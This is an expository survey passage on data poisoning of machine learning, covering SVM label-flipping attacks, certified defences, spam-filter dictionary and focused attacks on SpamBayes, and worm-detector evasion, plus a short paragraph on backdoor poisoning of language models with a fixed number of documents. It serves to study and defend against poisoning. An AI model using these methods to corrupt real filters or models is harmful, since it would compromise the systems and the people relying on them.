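A linear SVM is vulnerable because an attacker can give a poisoned point a feature vector of any length. Bounded kernels limit this length, which is the square root of k(x, x) in the kernel's feature space. The Gaussian kernel is bounded because the length is 1 for every input. Linear and other polynomial kernels are unbounded.

In an SVM without the constant b, the limit keeps one added point from moving the weights by more than C times the point's length. The point pulls on the weights with at most that much force, and the term ½‖w‖² resists with a force at least as large as the distance the weights have moved. With the Gaussian kernel, every point has length 1, so one added point can change the score of any input by at most C. If C = 1, every input that scored above 1 before the attack keeps its label.

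Robust statistics had established results of this kind well before the attack on MNIST. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, gave conditions under which a classifier's influence is bounded, and treated SVMs as a special case. They argued that many learners with convex losses are in fact robust. In *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), they considered learners that predict a number by minimising the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where λ is the strength of the penalty and ‖f‖ plays the part of ‖w‖. If the kernel is bounded and the slope of the loss never exceeds some limit, then adding one point to make a training set of n moves the model by at most

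2 × (largest length of an input) × (steepest slope of the loss) / (λn).

*Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) gives a matching limit on influence for a general class of smooth losses. Both conditions matter. Least squares violates the slope condition, so a training point's influence is unbounded even with a Gaussian kernel.

Christmann and Steinwart illustrated the result with 101 points scattered around the line y = x, for x between −5 and 5. They added up to three false points at x = 100 and y = 0. The false points greatly changed the predictions of a model with a linear kernel, but those of a model with a Gaussian kernel stayed stable. However, a bounded kernel like the Gaussian doesn't protect predictions where the model has little or no clean data. The researchers warn that a single point can have a large effect there if the model is flexible enough.

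The limit is proportional to C, or to 1/λ, so an SVM that tries hard to fit every training point has a weak or useless guarantee. The limit also applies to each added point separately, so ten points can together change a score by up to 10C. A bounded kernel stops one extreme point from doing unlimited damage, but an attacker can still do damage with a larger number of ordinary points.

### Flipping labels

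An attacker who can change only labels cannot add extreme points. This restriction is realistic for a system that learns from user feedback, such as a spam filter with a "not spam" button. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels and must choose which ones. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so practical attacks use good approximations.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert published a label-flipping attack on SVMs in 2012. It looks for false labels that a new SVM can fit well but the original SVM fits badly, so that training on them will move the boundary far. The attack makes two copies of each training example, one with each label, and uses a variable set to 0 or 1 to determine which copy counts. It then alternates between two easier problems, first training an SVM with the variables fixed, then holding that SVM fixed and setting the variables to flip the labels it fits best compared with the original.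 Allowing the variables to take values between 0 and 1 keeps both steps fast, and at the end the attack flips the labels whose variables have the highest values.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues revised this attack and compared it with three others in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015). One of them tends to flip reserve points, because a point that the SVM classifies confidently is likely to become a support vector when its label changes. Flipping a point that is already an error support vector achieves less, because its α is already at the maximum. The attack also coordinates its flips in the two classes so that they all turn the boundary the same way. Another builds up groups of flips by trial and error, keeping those that do the most damage together. It was often the most harmful attack, but also by far the slowest.

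In one test on artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 training labels raised the error of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%, an increase of almost twice the flipping rate. On five real datasets, with 500 training examples from each, the four attacks brought the error close to 50% when 20% of the labels were flipped, which is no better than tossing a coin. Simpler methods, such as flipping labels at random or flipping those nearest to the boundary, barely reached 30%. As in Diochnos's example of grouped inputs, much of the harm comes from the attacker's choice of targets.

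Xiao and colleagues remark that these results somewhat contradict the advice to use bounded kernels. They explain that limiting the size of points doesn't help when the attacker doesn't change the points. The theory and the experiment are still compatible, because the theoretical limit is so loose that it rules out very little. Flipping a label removes one pull on a score and adds the opposite one, so with a Gaussian kernel and no constant, each flip can change a score by up to 2C. The artificial test used C = 1, so 20 flips could change a score by up to 40, while a score of 1 is enough to be outside the margin.

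A curved boundary may make an SVM even more vulnerable, because well-chosen label flips can bend it locally. But flipping the labels of the points furthest from the boundary worked rather well against linear SVMs and poorly against those with a Gaussian kernel, as one would expect if a Gaussian support vector mainly affects nearby inputs.

All these attackers knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The researchers also assumed that every label is equally hard to flip, although a user who reports an obvious advertisement as legitimate may be easier to catch than one who misreports a borderline message.

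### The fewest flips that change one prediction

A targeted attacker cares about a single input. A loan applicant, for example, might want to know how few training labels would have to change for a model to approve the loan. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness of a training set as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the chosen input the label the attacker wants.

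They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which makes finding the number NP-hard. The proof translates a known hard problem about networks, which is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1, and each link becomes a point labelled +1 that combines the features of its two nodes with one extra feature. The chosen input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. The extra feature must then have a negative weight, so a link's point can stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which means that the attacker has flipped that node's label. The fewest flips therefore correspond to the smallest set of nodes. (This reasoning requires the constant b to be zero. With a free constant, a classifier that counts the features present fits every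 label without any flips. Adding enough positive training points with all features at zero repairs the proof.)

Finding the minimum number of label flips is hard in the worst case, but this gives little protection because an attacker doesn't need the exact minimum. Gupta and colleagues find an upper limit on that number in less than two minutes per input. They add many copies of the chosen input with the wanted label, train a classifier, and count the original training points that it gets wrong. Flipping those points' labels is enough to satisfy the definition. On 1,404 training images of handwritten 0s and 4s, the upper limit averaged 10.79 flips, or less than 1% of the labels. For one image of a 0, changing two training labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make a linear classifier classify it as a 4.

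But the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, and training may return a different one. An SVM doesn't have to fit every label, so if only two are false, keeping the old boundary and leaving both points as error support vectors may give a lower training objective. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had found in the digit data and trained a new classifier, the chosen input received the label the attacker wanted only 17% of the time. The attack succeeded 33% of the time on census records and 98% on images of clothing, where it flipped many more labels.

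The measure can also make a dataset look safer than it is. If no linear classifier fits the clean labels, the count includes all the flips needed to make the data separable, which an attacker can skip. On one set of sentences labelled by sentiment, the upper limit averaged 1,758 flips out of 6,920 labels. An older method, which uses knowledge of the victim's model and the influence formula, selected an average of 67 flips on the same data, and retraining with those flips produced the attacker's intended label 61% of the time.

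## Why are some datasets easy to poison and others hard?

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that an attacker can give an undefended linear or logistic regression any weights they want by adding a single poisoned point, however many clean points there are. The proof assumes the attacker can choose any feature values for that point. Real attackers face limits, and on some datasets these limits are enough for an ordinary linear classifier to withstand the best known attacks.

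### The same attacks on seven datasets

Suya and colleagues ran four leading attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using seven datasets. They added poison equal to 3% of the clean training set, and the victim used no defence. Three of the datasets are pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. Adult holds census records, Dogfish holds pictures of dogs and fish described by features from a neural network, and Enron holds spam and legitimate email. The researchers made the seventh, filtered Enron, by removing 3% of the Enron messages, all near the clean SVM's boundary. The table shows the results of the best attack on the SVM.

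| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Error increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 |

The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, so how easy a dataset is to poison depends more on the data than on the choice of attack. The datasets ranked similarly with logistic regression.

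A model's error on clean data poorly predicts how much poisoning will increase that error. The SVM misclassifies more than a fifth of Adult without poisoning, yet poisoning adds only 3.2 percentage points. On filtered Enron, it classifies almost everything correctly until its training data is poisoned. On MNIST 6–9, the increase is small but makes the error ten times as large.

### Separation, spread and reach

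A dataset that resists four attacks might still be vulnerable to a fifth, so Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack in a simple case. Each example is one number, and each class follows a bell curve. The two curves have the same width, and the classes are equally common. The model's weight can only be 1 or −1, its constant can take any value, and poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The best attack uses only points at the two limits, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u.

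This poison does the most damage if it reverses the sign of the weight. Suppose the classes are tight clusters at −m and m, with m at least 1. The correct classifier has no loss on the clean data but a loss of 1 + u on each poisoned point. The reversed classifier fits the poison perfectly and has an average loss of 1 + m on the clean data. At a poisoning rate of ε, the learner therefore prefers the reversed classifier when

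ε(1 + u) > 1 + m.

With 3% poison and clusters at −1 and 1, the attacker needs u to be above about 66. If the clusters lie at −4 and 4, u must be above about 166. (The three-point example needed only u = 34 because its weight could also shrink.)

If the attacker can't reverse the weight, the poison can still shift the boundary towards one class. This misclassifies only the clean examples that the boundary passes over, which are few if the classes are far apart and tightly bunched. But wide separation makes a successful reversal more damaging. With class averages four standard deviations apart, a reversal raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%.

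A linear model reduces the many features of a real example to a single number, w·x. Suya and colleagues use the clean model's weights as w to calculate three quantities. The separation is the distance between the two classes' average values of w·x. The spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes. The projected size of the constraint set is the distance between the highest and lowest values of w·x among all permitted examples. In a spam filter, this is the gap between the most spam-like and the least spam-like message that anyone could submit.

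For the hinge loss, they prove that

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + projected size).

The proof bounds the poisoned model's error by its average loss on clean data, since every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. Adding ε times the model's loss on the poison gives a total that is at least as large. The poisoned model minimises this total, so the clean model's total can't be smaller. Under the clean model, no permitted point has a loss above 1 plus the projected size, as long as the boundary passes through the constraint set.

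If the clean loss is 0.05 and the projected size is 4, then 3% poison can't push the error rate above 0.05 + 0.03 × (1 + 4) = 0.20. With a projected size of 50, the limit is 1.58, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. A high limit doesn't prove that a dataset is vulnerable, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their three quantities can't predict the actual error increase.

Comparing datasets requires ratios of separation, spread and projected size, because doubling every weight doubles all three without changing any predictions. The separation between the classes is 6.92 times the spread on MNIST 6–9 but only 1.18 times on Enron. It is 0.24 of the projected size of the constraint set on MNIST 6–9 and 0.01 on Enron, so poisoned digits can range over about four times the gap between the classes, and poisoned emails over about a hundred times. Neither ratio alone is enough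 to explain how vulnerable a dataset is. Dogfish has a higher ratio of separation to spread than MNIST 4–9 (5.14 against 4.44), but poisoning does more damage on Dogfish, perhaps because its constraint set is larger relative to the separation.

Adult has the highest ratios, but only because the researchers left out the test examples that the clean model gets wrong. When they included those examples, the ratios matched Adult's final error rather than its error increase. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how many new mistakes the poison causes, but it makes Adult weaker evidence for the theory.

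Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, and it rests on just seven datasets, two of which are versions of the same one. They have some preliminary evidence of cause. When they gradually changed one factor on MNIST 1–7 and held the other fixed, the vulnerability also changed gradually. They also trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. Better features increased both ratios and reduced the damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the error increase. The same pictures can therefore be easy or hard to poison, depending on which features the designer uses to represent them.

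### Calculating the worst case

A defender can limit which points an attacker can use by discarding unusual points before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much damage any attack could still do. They combined a sphere filter, which removes points too far from the average of their class, with a slab filter, which measures this distance only along the line joining the two class averages. In the first experiments, the filters used the true averages, which poison can't affect. No real defender knows these, so the results show what an ideal filter could achieve.

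For any weights θ, let

U(θ) = clean training loss at θ + ε × (largest loss at θ of any point that passes the filter).

The learner minimises its total loss, so after any attack that total is at most U(θ), whichever θ one picks. Suya and colleagues' limit comes from trying only the clean model's weights. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the weights that give the lowest limit:

1. Find the permitted point with the largest loss under the current weights, and record it.
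2. Adjust the weights to fit the clean data and this point better.
3. Repeat until there are as many recorded points as the attacker may add.

The recorded points are themselves an attack. If the total loss they cause is close to the lowest U found, no other attack can raise that loss much further. The search depends on a convex loss. Treating the result as a limit on test loss also requires assuming that the training set is large enough for training and test loss to be similar, and that discarding some clean outliers hardly changes the model.

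Even with 30% poison, the method certified that the test error would stay below about 7% for MNIST 1–7 and about 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks tested got it above 4%. But for IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the ideal filter. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of which have little to do with whether the writer liked the film. Each such word gives the attacker another feature to manipulate but doesn't move the classes further apart. The calculated upper limits on the error for text were also well above what the attacks achieved, so the true worst case may be higher than 23%.

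A practical filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may include poison. With up to 5% poison, relying on these estimates made little difference on the two image datasets, and both could still be certified as resilient. With 30%, the error on MNIST 1–7 reached 40%, because the poisoned points had pulled a class average towards them. This rotated the slab and let in points that the ideal filter would have rejected.

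### Poison that looks normal

Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab filters, which used averages estimated from the poisoned data. The others removed points far from their nearest neighbours, points outside the main directions in which the data vary, and points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly.

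They proved that crowding the poisoned points together, as their attacks do to avoid detection, does not weaken an attack on an SVM or logistic regression. This holds provided that the permitted inputs for each class form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted inputs is also permitted. The attacker can then use copies of just two points, one for each class, to produce any weights that many different points could produce. For the hinge loss, this is because points that violate the margin affect the weights in proportion to their features, so ten copies of their average have exactly the same effect as ten separate points.

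In the fastest attack, the attacker first picks a bad model, then looks for two points whose effect on the weights cancels that of the clean data at that model, so that training stops there. On Enron, this attack took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the error to 17%, while an attack based on the influence formula took 286 minutes. Knowing the final model in advance also helps the attacker get past the filter that removes badly fitted points, because the attacker can choose points that the bad model will fit well.

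With 3% poisoned data, the strongest attack raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters the defender used. Another attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but hardly affected MNIST 1–7, in line with the earlier certificate. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the filters didn't get past them.

With the sphere filter in place, a stronger penalty on large weights generally made poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how far one point can move the model. Koh and colleagues suggest that a heavily penalised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data well, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data.

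Some of this success depended on the attacker knowing the training procedure. When the defender switched to the logistic loss, or trained with a single pass over the data, the filter for badly fitted points prevented much of the damage. The attacks still worked against the other four defenses.

Suya and colleagues used Enron to test whether filtering works by shrinking the constraint set. Without a filter, 3% poison raised the SVM's error from 2.9% to 34.8%. With the sphere and slab filters, the error rose from 3.2% to 28.8%. Filtering increased the ratio of separation to projected size from 0.01 to 0.11, above Dogfish's 0.05, but the damage was still more than three times that on Dogfish. The likely reason is that filters can keep out extreme messages but can't make ordinary spam and business mail less alike, so the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18.

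### The lethal dose

All these results concern particular learners and filters. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that the amount of poison even the best possible learner can tolerate depends on how much clean data the task requires. Under their conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input's label reliably, then no learner given N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

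For example, suppose the best learner needs 500 examples to recognise a picture. With a training set of 50,000, the conjectured limit is around 100 poisoned examples, or 0.2% of the total. For an easier picture that needs only 50 examples, the limit is around 1,000. Either figure could be several times too high or too low because the constant is unknown. The intuition is that if 100 of the 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random 500 will include one of them on average, so samples of the size the learner needs can no longer be relied on to be clean.

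Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples to be likely to see a given input. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of that input, and an attacker who corrupts them all leaves the learner no way to learn its label. In another task, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. When an input is almost as close to the second-nearest class centre as to the nearest, classifying it correctly requires more clean data and tolerates less poison. This fits the role of separation in Suya and colleagues' results.

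The conjecture is hard to apply because n is usually unknown. It also assumes an attacker who can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. Suya and colleagues point out that, because of this assumption, the conjecture can greatly overstate the danger from attacks that only add points to raise the average error.

Wang and colleagues offer some practical support, using a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. When they also trained the models on altered copies of the images, the models needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the guaranteed tolerance to poison roughly doubled. This matches the predicted proportion, but the experiment doesn't test whether another defence could do better. The guarantee also assumes that any poison in a part of the data ruins the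 model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, and in some cases this gives stronger guarantees with 10 parts than with 1,000.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the conjecture directly, but some experiments are relevant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined whether inputs that are easy to learn are hard to poison. They trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 many times and recorded how consistently the networks labelled each test image correctly during training. They then altered 1% of the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give one test image a chosen wrong label. Among pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time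 on the 50 images most consistently labelled correctly and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently labelled correctly.

This fits the conjecture, but consistency during training only roughly approximates n. Across 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between consistency and the same attack's success was just −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the pattern did not hold, and in one test the least consistent images were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the networks not having learned the task well.

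For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues can calculate a lower bound on the number of label flips needed to meet their definition of a successful attack. They split the training set into parts small enough for an exact search, find the fewest flips that would work in each part, and add the results. A classifier that fits all the altered labels must also fit those in every part, so the sum can't exceed the true minimum for the whole set.

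If n stays fixed, the conjectured limit grows in proportion to the training set. Ordinary training may tolerate far less poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents made language models produce garbled text whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only what the best learner can tolerate. A fixed number of poisoned examples isn't always enough, however. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studied language models during fine-tuning, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones taught a model to answer "Michael" in German, but 400 did not.

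## Why do spam filters that score words one by one fail under attack?

Enron's email was the easiest of seven datasets to poison when the target was a linear model, which sets the weights of all the words together. Many spam filters use a simpler method, scoring each word separately based only on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Attackers can poison such a filter with a message containing a whole dictionary, without the optimisation that attacks on SVMs need.

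### Naive Bayes

The standard learner of this kind is naive Bayes. It starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one factor for each word in the message:

odds of spam = starting odds × product of [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)].

Here P(w | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word w. If "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 10. If "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, it divides those odds by 10, so the two words together leave the odds unchanged.

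Multiplying the factors is correct only if the words within each class occur independently of one another, and real words don't. A message that contains "York" very probably contains "New" as well, yet naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. Assuming independence makes learning practical because the filter needs only two counts per word, while even 30 words have more than a billion possible combinations. But a learner that ignores combinations can't detect that a message is absurd as a whole, so it treats a message with 90,000 different words as ordinary evidence about each of them.

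### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes, an open-source filter, had over 700,000 downloads when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program and one component of SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm. How much an attack would harm each of these filters depends on what else that filter takes into account.

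SpamBayes first gives each word a raw score:

P(w) = (share of spam with w) / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w).

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, uses Bayes' rule to derive a word's score as the probability that a message containing that word is spam, assuming that half of all mail is spam. The score is 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word found only in spam.

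A raw score based on one message would be far too confident, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a neutral value. If N(w) training messages contain the word, the smoothed score is

f(w) = (s × x + N(w) × P(w)) / (s + N(w)),

where x is the neutral value, 0.5 by default, and s is its strength, 1 by default. A word seen once, in spam, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75. After 50 spam messages its smoothed score is 0.99.

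To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. If n words count, then

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ log f(w)),

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w))),

message score = (1 + S − H)/2.

F(t) is the probability that n scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would give a total below t. This is the chi-square distribution function with 2n degrees of freedom. S is close to 1 when the words have high scores, and H is close to 1 when they have low ones. Two words that each score 0.9 give a message score of 0.96, and two that each score 0.1 give 0.04. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

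### Why every extra word helps the attacker

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the victim trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The second assumption is realistic because the messages are spam. Unlike label flipping, the attack works with correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't stop it.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word. It now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98%, and still in 1% of the legitimate ones, so its raw score rises to 1.98/(1.98 + 1) = 0.66. The same 101 messages affect other words very differently, as these smoothed scores show:

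| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Poisoned training messages hardly change the scores of common words, which are based on thousands of clean messages, but they can easily change the scores of rare words, which are based on very few. Huang and colleagues point out that most words are rare, since a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its popularity rank. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's next message, but several rare words probably will, so the attacker wants to poison as many as possible.

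Nelson and colleagues observe that adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word. Raising a word's score also never lowers the score of a message that contains it, because it raises S and lowers H. Each extra word can therefore only help the attacker, and the best attack message contains every word that the next legitimate message might use. Repeating a word within a message has no extra effect, because SpamBayes records only whether the word is present, but a single message can shift the scores of tens of thousands of words.

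The effect on a whole message can be large. For example, a legitimate message might have only ten words that count, each found in 50 legitimate training messages and no spam. The 101 attack messages raise its score from almost 0 to 0.82, so SpamBayes labels it unsure. If each word had appeared in only five legitimate training messages, the score would have risen to almost 1.

### The dictionary attack

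Nelson and colleagues tested this on the TREC 2005 corpus, which contains 92,189 messages and combines Enron email with added spam. They trained SpamBayes on sets of up to 10,000 messages, half of them spam in the main test. One version of the attack put all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary into every attack message. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings. A third, idealised version simulated an attacker who could include every possible word.

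With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that error rate. This might suit a spammer, since a victim who turns off the filter sees all the advertisements.

Barreno and colleagues later reported fuller results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

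| Attack | Labelled legitimate (%) | Labelled unsure (%) | Labelled spam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 2.5 | 0 |
| English dictionary | 66 | 23 | 12 |
| Usenet words | 47 | 29 | 24 |
| Every word | 4.6 | 12 | 83 |

The poisoned filter caught at least 98% of spam, up from 80%, because the attack raised the scores of nearly all messages. But if half of the mail is spam and "unsure" counts as a mistake, the Usenet attack raised the overall error by about 15 percentage points, far more than the poisoning rate.

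The 1% figure counts messages, so it understates how much text the attacker added. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail in the Usenet version of the attack, and 7 times as many in the other version. Each attack message was about 300 times as long as an ordinary one. In SpamBayes, a long message adds as much to the count of each word it contains as a short one does, so a limit on length would help. If the filter ignored messages with more than 1,000 different words, the attacker would need 90 messages to cover the Usenet list once, and about 9,000 to match the 101-message attack. But Huang and colleagues note that an attacker who knows more about the victim's vocabulary can choose a smaller dictionary that works at least as well.

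Nelson reproduces four real emails that resemble such attacks. None contains an advertisement, and three contain many rare words. This doesn't prove that anyone was trying to poison a filter, since spammers also add innocent words to get a message past a filter that has already been trained.

### Blocking one particular message

An attacker may instead want to stop a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In the focused attack, the attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. These attack messages can be much shorter than a dictionary.

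Nelson and colleagues started with a clean inbox of 5,000 messages and chose 20 legitimate messages as targets, attacking each one separately. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter's label changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it changed for 32%.

Guessing only some of the words can be enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. The other words' scores fall because each attack message adds to the total number of spam messages. In the example above, a word found in 500 spam messages would go from appearing in 10% of spam to 9.8%.

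The attack was considerably stronger in later experiments. In *Developing Causative Attacks*, 100 attack messages changed the label of nearly every target when the attacker knew half of its words. Barreno and colleagues used only about ten attack messages in an inbox of 1,000. These changed the label of 70% of targets when the attacker guessed 30% of the words, and 94% when the attacker guessed half. But with 30% guessed, 65% of targets were labeled unsure and only 5% were labeled spam. Whether the victim misses the bid then depends on where the email program puts unsure messages.

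### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The filter trains on a small set of trusted messages, then trains again with one new message added. If the second version makes substantially more mistakes than the first on a separate set of labelled messages, the filter discards the new message.

The first test used 20 messages for training and 50 for checking, and repeated the comparison five times with different samples. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated dictionary messages from ordinary spam. The small training set makes the test sensitive, because one dictionary message has far more influence among 20 messages than among 10,000.

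Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with 100 messages for training and 100 for checking. RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, but it also wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When there was no attack, RONI lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary spam apparently makes the filter less accurate.

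RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even in the second case, the filter still mislabelled 79% of the targets. RONI can detect only damage to the messages it checks, and these can't include the target of a focused attack because it hasn't arrived yet. RONI also examines one message at a time, so an attacker might get past it by spreading a dictionary over many messages that each do little harm, though neither test tried this.

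The defence also made training about a hundred times slower in Barreno and colleagues' unoptimised version, and they warn that it might reject new kinds of spam that the filter needs to learn from.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the cutoffs for spam and legitimate mail to fit the training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both kinds of message, so higher cutoffs might still separate them. The adjusted filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but when attack emails made up 1% of the training data, it labelled almost all spam as unsure.

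### Misleading a worm detector

Separate scoring causes similar trouble outside email. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, and a polymorphic worm changes its contents with each copy to avoid recognition. Polygraph (Karp, Newsome and Song, 2005) looks for short strings of bytes that stay the same in every copy because the worm can't work without them. One of its learners, a form of naive Bayes, multiplies the ratios P(string | worm) / P(string | innocent) for the strings in a piece of network traffic and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. It uses only strings that are more common in worms than in innocent traffic.

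*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes a way to defeat this learner, called the correlated outlier attack. The attacker finds strings that tend to occur together in a small share of innocent traffic and adds a random selection of them to each copy of the worm.

For example, suppose ten such strings always occur together, in 5% of innocent requests, and each copy of the worm includes three of them. Each string then appears in 30% of worm copies and 5% of innocent requests, a ratio of 6. An innocent request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A worm copy scores 6³, or 216, for its three strings, multiplied by the ratio for the strings every copy needs. If those occur together in one innocent request in 10,000, their ratio is 10,000 and the worm scores about 2.2 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks the innocent requests with all ten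 strings, which score 28 times as high.

The independence assumption causes the error. The learner calculates the chance of finding all ten strings in innocent traffic as 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, when it is one in twenty. Collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help, because every training label is already correct. The operator must either block 5% of legitimate requests or let the worm through. Polygraph's rule for setting the threshold lets the worm through if the blocked share would exceed the permitted false alarm rate.

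Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack works for a wide range of values but, as Nelson and colleagues point out, didn't test it on a real system. An attacker would also have to guess which strings occur together at a suitable rate in traffic that only the defender can see. Newsome and colleagues suggest that a spammer could similarly put words typical of job offers in spam. A filter trained on those messages might then block a real offer, and a cautious user might hesitate to mark them as spam.

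Scoring features together can create a different weakness. Another of Polygraph's learners raises an alarm only when traffic contains every string that all known copies of the worm share. An attacker can put 400 unnecessary strings in every copy, wait until the detector requires them all, and then drop one. The detector misses the worm until it collects a new copy and updates its rule. Then the attacker drops another string. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines. With this trick, the worm infected 33% of the machines before the detector had an accurate rule, compared with about 0.5% without the trick. The naive Bayes learner resists the trick because a missing string only lowers the worm's score, and the threshold depends on innocent traffic, which the extra strings don't affect.

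## How are anomaly detectors and clustering misled when there are no labels?

A dictionary attack works even though every poisoned message has the correct label, but many security systems learn without any labels. An anomaly detector builds a description of normal data from past examples and raises an alarm when a new example doesn't fit, so it can catch kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. A clustering algorithm groups examples by similarity. Analysts use it, for instance, to sort thousands of malicious programs into families.

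Without labels, defenders can't spot a poisoned example by finding that its label conflicts with those of similar clean examples. An anomaly detector treats whatever it trains on as normal, so an attacker can send it slightly unusual data until it treats the real attack as normal too.

### Moving the centre

The simplest anomaly detector averages its training examples to get a centre and raises an alarm for anything further from the centre than a fixed radius r. Intrusion detection systems often use this centroid method because it is fast. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector keeps updating the centre with new examples it has accepted.

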